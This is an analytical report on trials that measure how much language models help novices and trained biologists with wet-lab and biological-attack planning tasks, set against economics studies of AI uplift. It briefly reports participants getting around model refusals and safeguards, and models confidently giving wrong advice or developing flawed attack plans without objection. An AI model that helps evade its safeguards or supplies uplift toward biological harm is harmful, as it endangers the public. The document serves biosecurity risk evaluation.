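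The results surprised most people who had tried to predict them. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the outcome.

| Respondents | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, with models |
|---|---|---|
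| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, both for novices using models and for novices with only the internet. They expected the internet-only group to succeed more than four times as often as it did. Seventeen virologists are a small sample, but their error is a reason to be cautious about any risk estimate that relies on experts' guesses about what novices can do unaided.

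### How participants used the models

Members of the model group sent an average of 23 prompts a day. Some hardly used the models, while the heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens, the short chunks of text that models process. Four in ten never uploaded an image, although a picture of a failed experiment might have helped a model identify what went wrong.

In a commentary published by METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, one of the trial's senior authors takes this as a reason to think that trials may understate how much models can help. A trial tests a model with people who are still learning to use it, and outside developers may need months to build tools that make a new model more useful.

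The trial gives this argument little direct support. People who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not clearly more successful at keeping cells alive. Extra use may have brought little benefit, or the people who were struggling may have asked the most questions, which would hide a benefit.

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that some skills, such as avoiding contamination or recognising healthy cells, are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. Videos are part of the baseline, and with their help more than half of the internet group learned to keep cells alive, a skill scientists have traditionally learned from a mentor. This supports the claim by Jia and colleagues at SecureBio that novices can learn routine bench skills within weeks.

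Between the second week and the eighth, people with models came to think that the models were helping them less, while people without models became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so Hong and colleagues attribute the change in opinion to the models' shortcomings.

Those shortcomings were worst where participants had to make a technical choice. For keeping cells alive, the models gave step-by-step instructions that people could follow. Assembling DNA required participants to analyse genetic sequences and choose matching materials, and the models often got both wrong. Model users first requested materials sooner than internet users did, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates.

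Hong and colleagues offer this as one reason models do so well on tests of biological knowledge but help so little in the laboratory. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But experts write such questions in technical language and include the relevant details. A novice may not know which details are relevant, what to ask next, or whether the answer makes sense.

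### Bad advice behind the null result

In the trial's original figures, a lack of hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle to assembling DNA. Of the 77 people in the model group, 60 requested materials and 56 of those seemed to have chosen correctly, but only 12 completed the task. On those numbers, nearly four in five of the people who chose the right materials failed at the lab work.

Researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that many participants had requested several options, only some of which were right. Only 29 of the 60 used a workable approach in their final attempt. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded, about twice the success rate that the original figures implied.

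The other 31 could not have succeeded, however skilled they were at the bench, because they had made a mistake in planning that a correct written answer would have prevented. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models' own mistakes may account for part of the null result, and better models can avoid such mistakes. This weakens the result as support for the view that text cannot replace experience at the bench, which is how Olvera cites it.

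As a rough estimate, if all 60 people had started with a workable approach and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task. That would be 32% of the model group, compared with the 18% who succeeded in the internet group. The true figure would probably be lower, because people who found a workable approach were probably more capable than the rest.

Lab work was still an obstacle in the reanalysis. Seventeen of the 29 people with a workable approach failed. Fourteen members of the model group produced the virus, so even if all of them had also assembled the DNA, 18% of the group would have completed the core sequence. That would have been well above the internet group's 6.6%, but most of the model group would still have failed.

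These counts also cover only the model group. They help explain why its members failed, but the trial's main result is a comparison with people who had only the internet. If internet users made the same wrong choice just as often, the models' bad advice failed to help their users but did not leave them worse off. SecureBio also had a position to defend, since Mak co-wrote its essay arguing that people exaggerate the tacit-knowledge barrier. But the new count is based on participants' own notebooks, which make it fairly easy to verify whether a choice was right.

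Many participants never caught the mistake, and 27 were still using a wrong combination of materials in their last attempt, after as long as eight weeks. The organisers let anyone who had assembled some DNA submit it and learn within a day what they had made. But participants whose attempts produced nothing had nothing to submit, and could not easily tell whether the plan or their technique was to blame. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's doubt that novices can spot errors in a model's advice fits this evidence well.

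Novices in the computer-based trial seem to have done worse than the models partly because they rejected correct answers, whereas novices in the laboratory did badly partly because they acted on wrong ones. Telling novices to trust the models more would have helped in the computer-based trial but might have done harm in the laboratory. Both groups needed enough knowledge to tell good advice from bad. Specialists might have that knowledge, but neither trial gave them the same models, so neither shows whether specialists would have caught the errors.

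### What newer models might change

Active Site's trial took a team of four more than a year to prepare and run, and four new frontier models came out while it was under way. METR's commentary therefore recommends a new trial about every six months. It puts the cost of Active Site's trial at $1.9 million and argues that finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and that they handle poorly written prompts much better. That should especially help novices, who often do not know what information a model needs. The researchers expect that a trial with newer models could find greater uplift. However, this is evidence about the quality of the advice, and experiments can still fail when the advice is good, as the 17 people who failed with a workable approach show.

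Forecasters expected slow progress. After learning the 2025 results, the median respondent to a survey by Parry and colleagues predicted that 7% of the model group would complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. They made these forecasts before the reanalysis, which found that bench skill accounted for fewer of the failures than it had seemed to. Ten people in the model group had produced the virus but not completed the DNA task. If two of them had also completed the DNA task, the 2025 figure would have been 7.8%, which is above the forecast for 2026.

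The same respondents treated trials of this kind as only partly relevant to the risk of an outbreak. Learning the 2025 results lowered their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate, from 0.3% to 0.2%. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat in which 25% of participants succeeded with models and 5% without, a fivefold difference, the median rose to 0.7%, roughly double the original 0.3%.

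It is hard to say whether a real attacker would do better or worse than the trial's participants. Participants had nothing to hide, and Hong and colleagues gave them a working laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into a single project, all of which made success easier. But participants also worked half-days for only eight weeks, could not study or use the models between sessions, and could not ask another person for help. The forecasts that Righetti collected rise steeply between three months of effort and a year. If they are right, a persistent novice might do considerably better than these participants, even without a model.

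## What trials with trained scientists have found

Trained scientists should be better than novices at spotting a model's mistakes and asking it useful questions. How much they gain from a model is less certain, because the trials with them have been small and have tested written answers, not laboratory work. The early trials found no clear benefit. More recently, biologists with doctorates wrote much better laboratory plans with a model than without one, but the plans still contained errors that would have made them fail.

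### Experts and students using GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes the trial whose scores Walsh used to estimate the chance of completing a five-step attack. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. The five tasks ran from having the idea to releasing the agent. Graders scored the answers out of ten without knowing who had used GPT-4.

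Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy than experts without it, and the difference for students was 0.25. On completeness, the differences were 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons. If OpenAI had tested only total accuracy, it would not have needed the correction and the gain would have been significant, so there may have been a small real effect.

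The experts' measured gain in accuracy was more than three times the students', but the two groups used different versions of GPT-4. The experts had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly. The students had the standard version, and some spent a lot of time trying to get around its refusals. By one count, about 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with 1% of the experts'. A second count, which also included some technical errors, found a smaller gap, with 28 affected responses for students and 17 for experts. The research version also wrote longer lists and gave more figures and sources, some of them invented. Nobody can tell how much of the experts' larger gain came from their expertise and how much from the version they used.

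The students had a median age of 25 and were more educated and experienced than OpenAI had expected. About half used language models every day, while very few of the experts did. OpenAI declines to draw strong conclusions from comparing the two groups, which seems right. Its trial can't show that experts gain more than students, though it is sometimes cited as evidence of that, because it didn't give both groups the same model.

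### When the team matters more than the model

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND exercise in which 12 teams of three researchers played attackers. RAND suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with relevant biology experience and someone with experience of language models. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to plan an attack in one of four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a language model from summer 2023.

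Experts in biology and security scored the plans from 1 to 9 for feasibility. Teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than teams without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. None of the plans was good enough to be the basis for an effective attack.

Mouton and colleagues also gave one of the scenarios to three extra teams whose members had less varied backgrounds. The teams' scores for that scenario differed.

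| Team's background | Access | Score out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Internet only | 3.57 |
| Mixed | Internet and model A | 2.37 |
| Mixed | Internet and model B | 3.24 |
| Operational experience, little knowledge of biology or models | Internet and model A | 2.12 |
| Operational experience, little knowledge of biology or models | Internet and model B | 1.25 |
| Very experienced with models, no biology or operational experience | Internet and model B | 5.24 |

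The best and worst of these plans scored about four points apart, far more than the average difference between teams with and without a model. The two teams with operational experience did badly despite having a model. No similar team worked without one, so their scores don't show whether the model helped them.

The highest-scoring team resembled the person in the second test case above, who knows no biology but is very good with AI. Its members knew how to get past a model's safeguards, but Mouton and colleagues found that this made no difference. The biological part of the plan was good because the team had read the scientific literature carefully and interpreted it well, which anyone can do without a model. The score is also somewhat inflated, because only four experts marked this plan and they did so without the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a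 point on average. A similar reduction would have put the team second of the 15 teams, though still comfortably ahead in its own scenario.

Safeguards also make RAND's result harder to interpret. Model A refused many detailed questions, and its users often went back to searching the internet. Model B answered more readily, but in small pieces that needed checking, which slowed the teams down. The trial is therefore a fair guide to what an ordinary user could get from those models in 2023, but a weaker guide to what the models could have done without safeguards.

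### Writing a protocol for a difficult virus

The clearest gains among trained scientists come from trials that Anthropic ran before releasing its models. It asked biologists with doctorates to write a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a virus that is difficult to work with. Some had a Claude model, while others had only the internet. The consultancy Deloitte designed the marking scheme, which included 18 critical failures, any one of which would probably make the procedure fail.

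Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4.5 gives results for three models. It compares each model's users with their own internet-only group and gives the ratio of the two scores. Dividing the model users' score by that ratio gives the internet-only group's approximate score.

| Model | Score with model | Ratio to internet only | Implied internet-only score | Critical failures with model (of 18) |
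|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.40 | 1.32 | 0.31 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.50 | 1.82 | 0.27 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 1.97 | 0.34 | 5.8 |

The ratio rose only slightly between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, but the absolute gain rose from about 0.22 to 0.33. Participants had two days to finish in the Opus 4 trial and four in the Opus 4.5 trial. Comparing each group with its own control only partly corrects for this difference, since two extra days may help people with a model more or less than people without one.

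These gains are also measured against the internet alone, so they do not show how much Opus 4.5 would have helped biologists who already had an older model.

Anthropic repeated the exercise in 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview. Twelve biologists used Mythos Preview with its safeguards removed, ten used Claude Opus 4.6, and six had only the internet. None had worked on biological weapons or defence against them. Each had 16 hours over three days.

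Mythos Preview users averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6 users, and wrote significantly better protocols than the internet-only group. Average scores were reportedly 0.64 with Mythos Preview and 0.37 with the internet alone, a ratio of about 1.7. The ratio for Opus 4.5 was higher, at 1.97, even though its users made more critical failures than Mythos Preview users. The internet-only group had six people, so one unusually good or bad protocol could shift the ratio noticeably. Opus 4.6 users averaged about one more critical failure than Opus 4.5 users, despite having the newer model, but they had a day less to finish, and differences of this size between trials may mean very little.

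No participant produced a complete protocol. The best one written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, and all but two participants had at least four. If the 18 possible failures were equally likely and independent, an average of 4.3 failures per protocol would mean a 76% chance of avoiding each one and a less than 1% chance of avoiding all 18. The failures probably cluster in the weaker protocols, which would make a flawless one somewhat more likely.

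For Opus 4.5, Anthropic had said that an average below 4.5 critical failures would be an important signal of increasing capability. For Mythos Preview it lowered the threshold to 1.8, and the result was below the old threshold but well above the new one. The same calculation provides a good argument for the change. On its simple assumptions, a group averaging 4.5 failures would produce a flawless protocol less than 1% of the time, and a group averaging 1.8 would do so about 15% of the time. Anthropic had also said in advance that it might revise the threshold, but it should still expect outsiders to ask why it did so just before a model would have crossed the old one.

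Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview on the task five times without a human participant, giving it extra software tools. These runs averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the biologists who used the model. In the computer-based trial with novices, models working alone also often did better than the people using them. Five runs are too few to show that the biologists made the protocols worse, but there is no sign that their training removed many of the mistakes the model would have made without them.

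### Whether trained people catch a model's mistakes

Many of the novices in Active Site's trial followed bad advice for weeks. *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (Esvelt, 2025) describes something similar among trained biologists. Twelve people with graduate training in biology had an hour to predict what would happen if someone released a kind of engineered microbe that nobody has yet made. The participants did not know that a group of scientists was about to publish a 299-page report on the dangers.

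Ten biologists used Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the web, and they averaged 28.5 out of 100. Two other participants had only the web and averaged 43.5, but two people are far too few for a useful comparison. Esvelt also graded a 2010 magazine article on a related idea, and it scored 36, higher than the Claude users' average. The Claude users often got answers saying that the microbe could not grow, and they mostly accepted this.

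Esvelt, one of the report's authors, then questioned the same model while trying not to give away the answers. He asked it for examples, had it extend its reasoning, and asked it to reconsider its claims whether or not they were right. The model's summary of that conversation scored 80. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 3.5, scored 5 after similar questioning. Esvelt suggests from this that models pass through four stages: they cannot reason about a new threat, then they can do so for someone who already knows of it, then for an expert who does not, and finally for an unskilled person.

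The later stages are speculative, because Esvelt had no example of a model that had reached them. The difference between 28.5 and 80 is also hard to interpret, because someone who knows the answer knows which topics to ask about, and Esvelt acknowledges that he may have leaked information unintentionally. Claude Sonnet 3.5 also graded a summary it had written itself. The study does show fairly well that general training in biology did not protect people from making a confident mistake on an unfamiliar subject.

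In a second trial with Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave ten biologists with doctorates up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan involving a catastrophic biological agent. Outside experts judged none of the plans to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. In some cases, the participant proposed an unworkable idea and the model developed it at length without objecting. The model made the opposite mistake in Esvelt's study, where it wrongly dismissed a real danger. Both groups needed someone who knew enough about the particular subject to disagree with the model.

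Anthropic describes no comparison group for this second trial, so the trial cannot show how much the model helped. Anthropic also reports that people with closer expertise could consistently construct largely feasible scenarios, and it treats credible plans as something experts can already produce. If so, the biologists in the trial, despite their doctorates and access to the model, failed at a task that more specialised people can manage.

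More than a dozen specialists, including virologists, immunologists and biosecurity researchers, also tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic in open-ended sessions. They rated its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two of the biologists gave it a 3, the equivalent of consulting a knowledgeable specialist. Nobody gave it a 4, the rating for rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert.

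Several of these specialists independently said that the model helps most with subjects the user knows least about. This may be because specialists mainly need help outside their own fields. But one of them pointed out that people may be more impressed by answers on unfamiliar subjects because they cannot spot the errors. User ratings cannot distinguish between these explanations. Someone with the right speciality would have to check whether the advice was correct and whether the user could have found it elsewhere.

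Later models have not yet changed Anthropic's overall judgement. In the *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), Anthropic says, with some uncertainty, that the model still falls short of replacing rare expert talent.

### Why experts are hard to study

Experts differ widely in ability. One biologist may have spent years on a closely related virus while another with the same degree has never worked with viruses. If the first happens to be in the group without a model, the trial may show no benefit even if the model helps. Larger groups would even out such differences, but the expert groups in these trials had between 2 and 25 people in each condition. OpenAI says its own trial could detect only very large effects.

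Recruiting more people is expensive. It also carries some risk, because participants in any trial with realistic questions about biological attacks learn something about the subject. OpenAI limited the number of participants for this reason. It also required background checks and confidentiality agreements, and had the experts work at a secure site where staff watched their screens and took away their phones. It based each of the five tasks on a different agent and process so that no one would learn a whole pathway.

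Choosing a task is also difficult. If it is easy, most experts will complete it with or without a model, so the trial can detect only time savings. OpenAI found none, but its tasks took only 20 to 30 minutes each. Specialists who tested Mythos Preview said it could compress weeks of reading across several fields into one session, and a half-hour task is too short to show a saving like that. If the task is very hard, as Anthropic's protocol was, everyone fails and researchers can only compare how badly they failed.

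No published trial appears to measure how much a language model helps trained scientists at the laboratory bench. This is a serious gap because experts have the practical skill to act on good advice and may notice physical signs that an experiment is going wrong. Trials with written tasks capture neither advantage, so they could underestimate what a model adds for experts. They could also overestimate it if experienced people would have solved the same problems at the bench without help.

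One proposed remedy is for each expert to do some tasks with the model and matching tasks without it. Researchers would decide at random which tasks came with the model, and in what order. Each person then serves as their own comparison, so it no longer matters that one is a much better virologist than another. If *T* is the number of people needed in an ordinary trial with two equal groups, and *r* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people, the number needed for the same precision is roughly

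*N* = *T* × (1 − *r*) / 2

If *r* were 0.8, five experts who each did one task with the model and one without would give the same precision as 50 experts split between two groups. OpenAI's participants each did five tasks in random order, so OpenAI could have used a version of this design by giving everyone GPT-4 for only some of the tasks.

The saving depends on finding tasks that match in difficulty. Two problems that are equally hard for one virologist may differ greatly in difficulty for another who has worked on one of them. Experts may also learn something from the model that helps them when they later work without it, which would make the model look less useful than it is. Participants know when they have the model, and some may not try as hard when they don't. Long tasks are also a practical problem, since a second 16-hour protocol doubles the time each person spends and exposes them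 to more sensitive material.

A precise result from five experts may also not hold for experts in general. The design removes noise from differences in skill, but the model may help some people far more than others, and measuring how much the benefit differs between people requires a larger and more varied sample.

### How many steps experts needed help with

None of these trials shows that experts need a frontier model at only one or two steps. That would require a trial in which experts attempt the same complete pathway with and without a model, and the model turns failure into success at only one or two steps.

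OpenAI's trial comes closest because it tested all five stages. In both groups, GPT-4 users had higher accuracy scores on almost all the tasks, so there is no sign that the experts' gains were confined to one or two. Very few people scored 9 or 10 on any task except coming up with the idea, and OpenAI says that in principle only a 10 counts as completing the step. By that standard, nearly everyone failed the other four stages with or without GPT-4. They did not need the model at those stages in the sense used here, because it was not good enough to get them through. Each task concerned a different agent, so the five scores do not measure anyone's progress along a single pathway.

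RAND's teams worked on whole plans, but their separate scores for biology and operations give a slight hint of where a model might help. Teams with model A matched or beat the internet-only teams on operations in all four scenarios but did worse on biology in three. This would fit the idea that people with some biological training mainly need help with the operational steps. But each scenario had only one team of each kind, and Mouton and colleagues found that a team's focus could explain a gap between its two scores. One team with model A may have done badly on biology because it had concentrated on operations.

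Anthropic's protocol trials cover only the planning of laboratory work, which is a single step on most lists. Biologists with doctorates made four or more fatal mistakes on average while using a very capable model. They had more than one or two gaps if each possible mistake counts as a separate step, and if the whole protocol counts as one step, they failed it even with the model's help. Either way, they look more like the specialist with several gaps in the invented example than the one with only two. The trial did not include a virologist who had worked on the same virus, and her results might have been quite different.

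The claim that experts need a model for only one or two steps is therefore still an inference. It rests on the reasonable idea that people need less help with work they already know, and on specialists' impressions that a model is most useful outside their own fields. A trial could test the claim fairly directly by giving each expert matched tasks from their own speciality and from other parts of the pathway, some with a model and some without. If the claim is right, the model should make little difference to whether experts complete the familiar tasks, but should help them complete one or two unfamiliar tasks they would otherwise fail.

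## Whether novices or experts gain most

No published trial appears to have given novices and experts the same model and the same tasks. OpenAI's trial came closest, but its novices and experts used different versions of GPT-4. People who say one group gains more are therefore arguing mainly from what models can do and what each group lacks.

### Wider access and a higher ceiling

Much of the debate goes back to Sandbrink's *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), which distinguishes chatbots from biological design tools. Chatbots combine knowledge from many sources, adapt it to the reader, and can mention things the reader did not know to ask about. Sandbrink expected them mainly to give more people access to abilities that some people already have. Biological design tools are specialised models, trained on biological data, that propose new proteins or other biological parts.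 Sandbrink expected these to extend the limit of what highly skilled people can do. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) calls the first effect diffusion and the second amplification.

Chatbots can help specialists as well as novices by widening access to existing knowledge, so it is too simple to say that chatbots help novices and design tools help experts. Sandbrink's examples of past attackers whom a chatbot might have helped were a virologist with a doctorate, a microbiologist and the scientists of a state weapons programme. All of them had training and got stuck on something outside their own experience.

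Sandbrink also predicted that the two kinds of AI would converge, because chatbots would make design tools easier to use. By 2026 this had partly happened. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on three computer-based biology tasks, and every agent outperformed the median expert on all three. The agents were strongest where they could draw on published methods and weaker where they needed new reasoning.

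Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, found a similar pattern in protein design. They split a project into eight tasks and ran each general model ten times on each task. The two best models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, always found the right data and chose a suitable tool, but they got full marks on design strategy in only two and three of their ten runs, respectively. Multiplying success rates across the eight tasks gives Gemini 3 Pro about a 3% chance of completing the project, and every other model zero. Seven of the 15 models refused every task, so the results leave out some of the strongest models of 2025 and everything newer.

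Eleven experts did part of the project without AI. They averaged 0.86 out of 1 at operating a design tool, equal to the best model's score. At planning the project they averaged 0.55, while the best models scored about 0.9. The experts had only an hour to plan and the planning score measured completeness, so some of them may have left out steps that seemed obvious.

A general model of that period could therefore do much of the routine work of using a design tool, but the user still had to supply most of the judgement about what to design. Novices could use the tools with its help, but they couldn't achieve as much with them as experts could. The gap may not last. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Transformer that he expects people to start sending their biological questions to AI agents soon.

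### The case for novices

One argument is that models improve novices' chances the most, because novices know the least and models supply knowledge. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, Moulange said that AI developers had used a version of this argument to justify testing novices first, reasoning that people with doctorates were already too good to gain much.

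Novices start lowest, which leaves them room to improve but does not mean that a model will help them. With only the internet, they got about 5% of the answers right in Zhang and colleagues' trial, and 6.6% of them completed the core laboratory tasks in Active Site's. From these similar starting points, access to models more than tripled novices' accuracy on the computer-based tasks but did not raise the completion rate in the laboratory.

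Whether models supply what novices lack depends on the task. Sandbrink expected them to pass on small tricks that nobody had written down and to connect knowledge from different specialities, but to do little for muscle memory. This was a good forecast of the laboratory trial, but it left out an important need, which is a way to recognise bad advice. The models gave novices usable instructions for keeping cells alive, but they also gave many people a wrong plan for assembling DNA, and those people could not tell it was wrong. A model that gives bad advice confidently doesn't help novices recognise it.

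Novices might not gain the most even from a model that supplied most of what they lack. As the eight-step example showed, fixing one or two weaknesses does little for someone who has many others. The argument that novices gain most is strong for written questions, which depend almost entirely on knowledge, but it weakens as a project requires more things that the model can't provide.

### The case for experts

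The argument that experts gain most is that they ask better questions, catch more of a model's errors, and already have the physical skills to turn advice into results. Moulange compares them to software engineers, who he thinks gain much more from the coding tool Claude Code than people who have never programmed. Even getting started with such a tool takes some skill.

Good questions clearly matter, since Esvelt got much better answers than trained biologists did from the same model. But he already knew the subject, and the biologists' general training had not led them to the right questions. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) found something similar when people taught themselves a technical subject with a model's help. Skill at drawing out, filtering and checking the model's answers predicted who gained, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People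 with little of that skill gained little or even did worse. Giving participants a map of the subject's main concepts narrowed the spread of results. Some of the advantage in asking questions may therefore come from practice with AI, and a good study guide may give other people part of it.

The evidence that experts catch errors is weaker still. Esvelt's biologists mostly accepted a false claim, and the biologists who used Mythos Preview made about as many critical mistakes as the model did alone. But both groups were working outside their specialities. A virologist checking advice about a virus she has worked on for years would probably do better, but nobody has published a trial testing this.

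The most convincing argument that experts gain most is that they have the physical skill to carry out a model's plans. In Active Site's trial (Hong and colleagues), more than half of the model users with a workable plan for assembling DNA failed to assemble it. Experienced biologists with the same plan would presumably have failed less often, so the plan would have been more useful to them. The trial could not test this because 84% of participants scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale of biological experience.

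People with the expertise to use a model's advice tend not to need it. An experienced biologist, for example, might well have come up with a workable plan herself. Those who gain most should be people who have the general skills but lack a particular piece of knowledge, such as a scientist moving into a neighbouring field.

Moulange largely agrees. He told 80,000 Hours that most of the uplift comes "in the middle", because the most capable groups can already do terrible things and novices tend to fail even with help. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, described this as an S-shaped curve, with the chance of success plotted against expertise. The curve is nearly flat at both ends, where people are bound to fail or bound to succeed, and steep in between, where a little help makes a large difference.

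Who gains most from a model's help depends on how difficult the attack is. Novices may gain most on a fairly simple attack, since everyone else can manage unaided. If the attack requires something nobody has ever made, state programmes and the best academic laboratories may gain most, because nobody else is close enough to success for advice to matter. Two people can therefore disagree about who gains most because they have different attacks in mind.

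Moulange cites Anthropic's trials with biologists as support for his view. People with doctorates did gain on a written task in those trials, but neither novices nor leading specialists attempted the same task, so the trials don't show that people with intermediate expertise gained most.

### How the measure can decide the answer

The S-curve can be written as a formula. Suppose a model multiplies everyone's odds of success by the same number, *k*. A person whose chance of success was *p* without the model then has a chance of

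*q* = *kp* / (1 − *p* + *kp*)

With *k* set at 4, close to the figure that Zhang and colleagues estimated for novices, three invented people fare as follows.

| Person | Without the model | With the model | Relative uplift | Absolute uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 1% | 3.9% | 3.9-fold | 2.9 points |
| Specialist in a neighbouring field | 33% | 67% | 2-fold | 33 points |
| Specialist in her own field | 90% | 97% | 1.1-fold | 7 points |

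The novice gains the most relative uplift, and the specialist in a neighbouring field gains the most absolute uplift. The odds of success rise by the same factor, *k*, for all three. Under this formula, relative uplift is always greatest for the person with the lowest unaided chance of success, and absolute uplift is always greatest for someone whose unaided chance is 1 / (1 + √*k*), which is one third when *k* is 4.

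The eight-step example produces the same conflict without assuming that the model affects everyone's odds equally. Help at all eight steps raises the novice's chance of success about 43-fold, and help at two steps raises the specialist's about 7-fold. But the novice's chance rises by 16 percentage points, while the specialist's rises by 40.

The conflict also appears in the published trials. Novices in Zhang and colleagues' trial became about 3.4 times as accurate with models, while biologists using Claude Opus 4.5 scored about twice as high as those with the internet alone. But the biologists gained more in absolute terms, about 33 points out of 100 compared with about 12 percentage points for the novices. The tasks, models and marking schemes all differed, so these results can't settle who gains more, though either side could easily cite them.

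Relative uplift can be at most twofold for a person who already succeeds half the time, however good the model is. When few people succeed, the ratio also depends heavily on one or two of them. If two more model users had completed the core tasks in Active Site's trial, the ratio would have risen from 0.8 to 1.2, and the model would have appeared to help instead of hurt.

Absolute uplift is the better guide to harm, because it gives the number of extra successes to expect from a given number of attempts. Relative uplift is better for judging responsibility, because it shows what share of successes depended on the model. With a 43-fold uplift, about 98% of the novice's successes would not have happened without the model. For the specialist, with a 7-fold uplift, the share is about 86%.

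### Who becomes dangerous first

A model could help novices more by some measure and still make specialists dangerous sooner. A specialist can use a model's new ability almost as soon as it appears, whereas a novice has to wait until models can also make up for everything else the novice lacks. Trials with novices may therefore reveal the danger too late, because by the time novices succeed, models may have been helping specialists past their particular obstacles for years.

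Suppose the odds against success are 10 to 1 for a specialist and 1,000 to 1 for a novice, and each new generation of models improves everyone's odds fourfold. The specialist's chance of success passes 50% with the second generation, reaching about 62%. The novice's doesn't pass 50% until the fifth. A trial of 77 novices using second-generation models would expect about one success, and its organisers might reasonably report that the models were not yet dangerous, even though a specialist using the same models would probably succeed.

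Many past attackers had scientific training, which gives this argument some support. They include Aum Shinrikyo's attackers and the senior scientist at a US biodefence laboratory who allegedly carried out the 2001 letter attacks on Congress and journalists. Sandbrink thinks a chatbot might have helped Aum's lead scientist, who had misunderstood something basic. But the suspect in the 2001 attacks was a leading authority on the agent in the letters and probably needed no help.

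People like that suspect weaken the claim that experts give the earliest warning. They were dangerous before any model existed, so a trial with them would show little or no uplift. To give early warning about a *model*, a trial must use participants who fail without help but come close to succeeding. Scientists from neighbouring fields fit that description better than novices or leading specialists.

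Novices may matter more to total risk because there are so many of them, as some people argue, but that is not an objection to the point about timing.

A stronger reply is that the delay between specialists and novices may be short. The example assumed that the model only gives advice. Moulange thinks the danger rises sharply when a model can operate the tools itself, because people can then attempt projects with steps they could never have done themselves. When a model does a whole step, a novice and a specialist get the same result on the same day. The delay would then depend mainly on the steps people still have to do by hand.

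The trials published so far show no clear delay between when novices and experts began to benefit from models on written tasks. Novices and biologists with doctorates both did clearly better with models released in the first half of 2025. However, the two groups did different tasks, and better written answers don't establish that someone could carry out a successful attack. The trials therefore can't show which group would have become dangerous first.

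Novices are also more practical to test. A developer can recruit enough of them to get a fairly precise result, whereas trials with experts have often had ten people or fewer in each group, and an early warning from so few people is easy to miss or explain away. Moulange suspects that companies chose novices partly for this convenience, and he objects that being easy to measure was not a good enough reason to measure them first. Novice trials can give earlier warning if they record partial progress. In Active Site's trial, people who used a model got further through most of the individual steps than people without one, even though no more of them finished.

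### What happens in ordinary work

Economists have studied the same question in ordinary jobs, with far more people and no need for secrecy. In many of their experiments, weaker workers gained more from AI than stronger ones. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to answer an email from an imaginary boss by diagnosing a business problem and proposing a solution. The whole experiment took 21 minutes on average. With an AI assistant, people with less education improved by 1.24 standard deviations and people with more education by 0.83, which narrowed the gap between the two groups by three quarters.

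The assistant did not make the two groups equally capable. When everyone answered follow-up questions without it, the less educated people who had used it kept part of their gain but were again clearly behind the more educated ones.

Cruces and colleagues also review earlier studies with similar results. Among 5,172 customer-support agents, an AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by at least 30% for novices and hardly at all for the most experienced. Among 758 management consultants, those who started in the lower half for performance improved by 43% and those in the upper half by 17%.

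Other studies have found that experts gain more. An analysis of more than 160,000 software developers found that AI raised their output by 3.6% on average. According to Corvinus University, almost all of the increase came from experienced developers, whose output rose by 6.2%, even though newcomers used AI in a larger share of their code. Experienced developers also used AI to move into new areas of programming, much as a specialist might use it to fill a gap in a neighbouring field. But three field experiments that Cruces and colleagues cite found larger gains among less experienced developers, so the results conflict even within one profession.

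In a field experiment with Kenyan entrepreneurs, an AI business adviser had no clear effect on average. Entrepreneurs who had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with it, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they differed in which advice they chose to follow.

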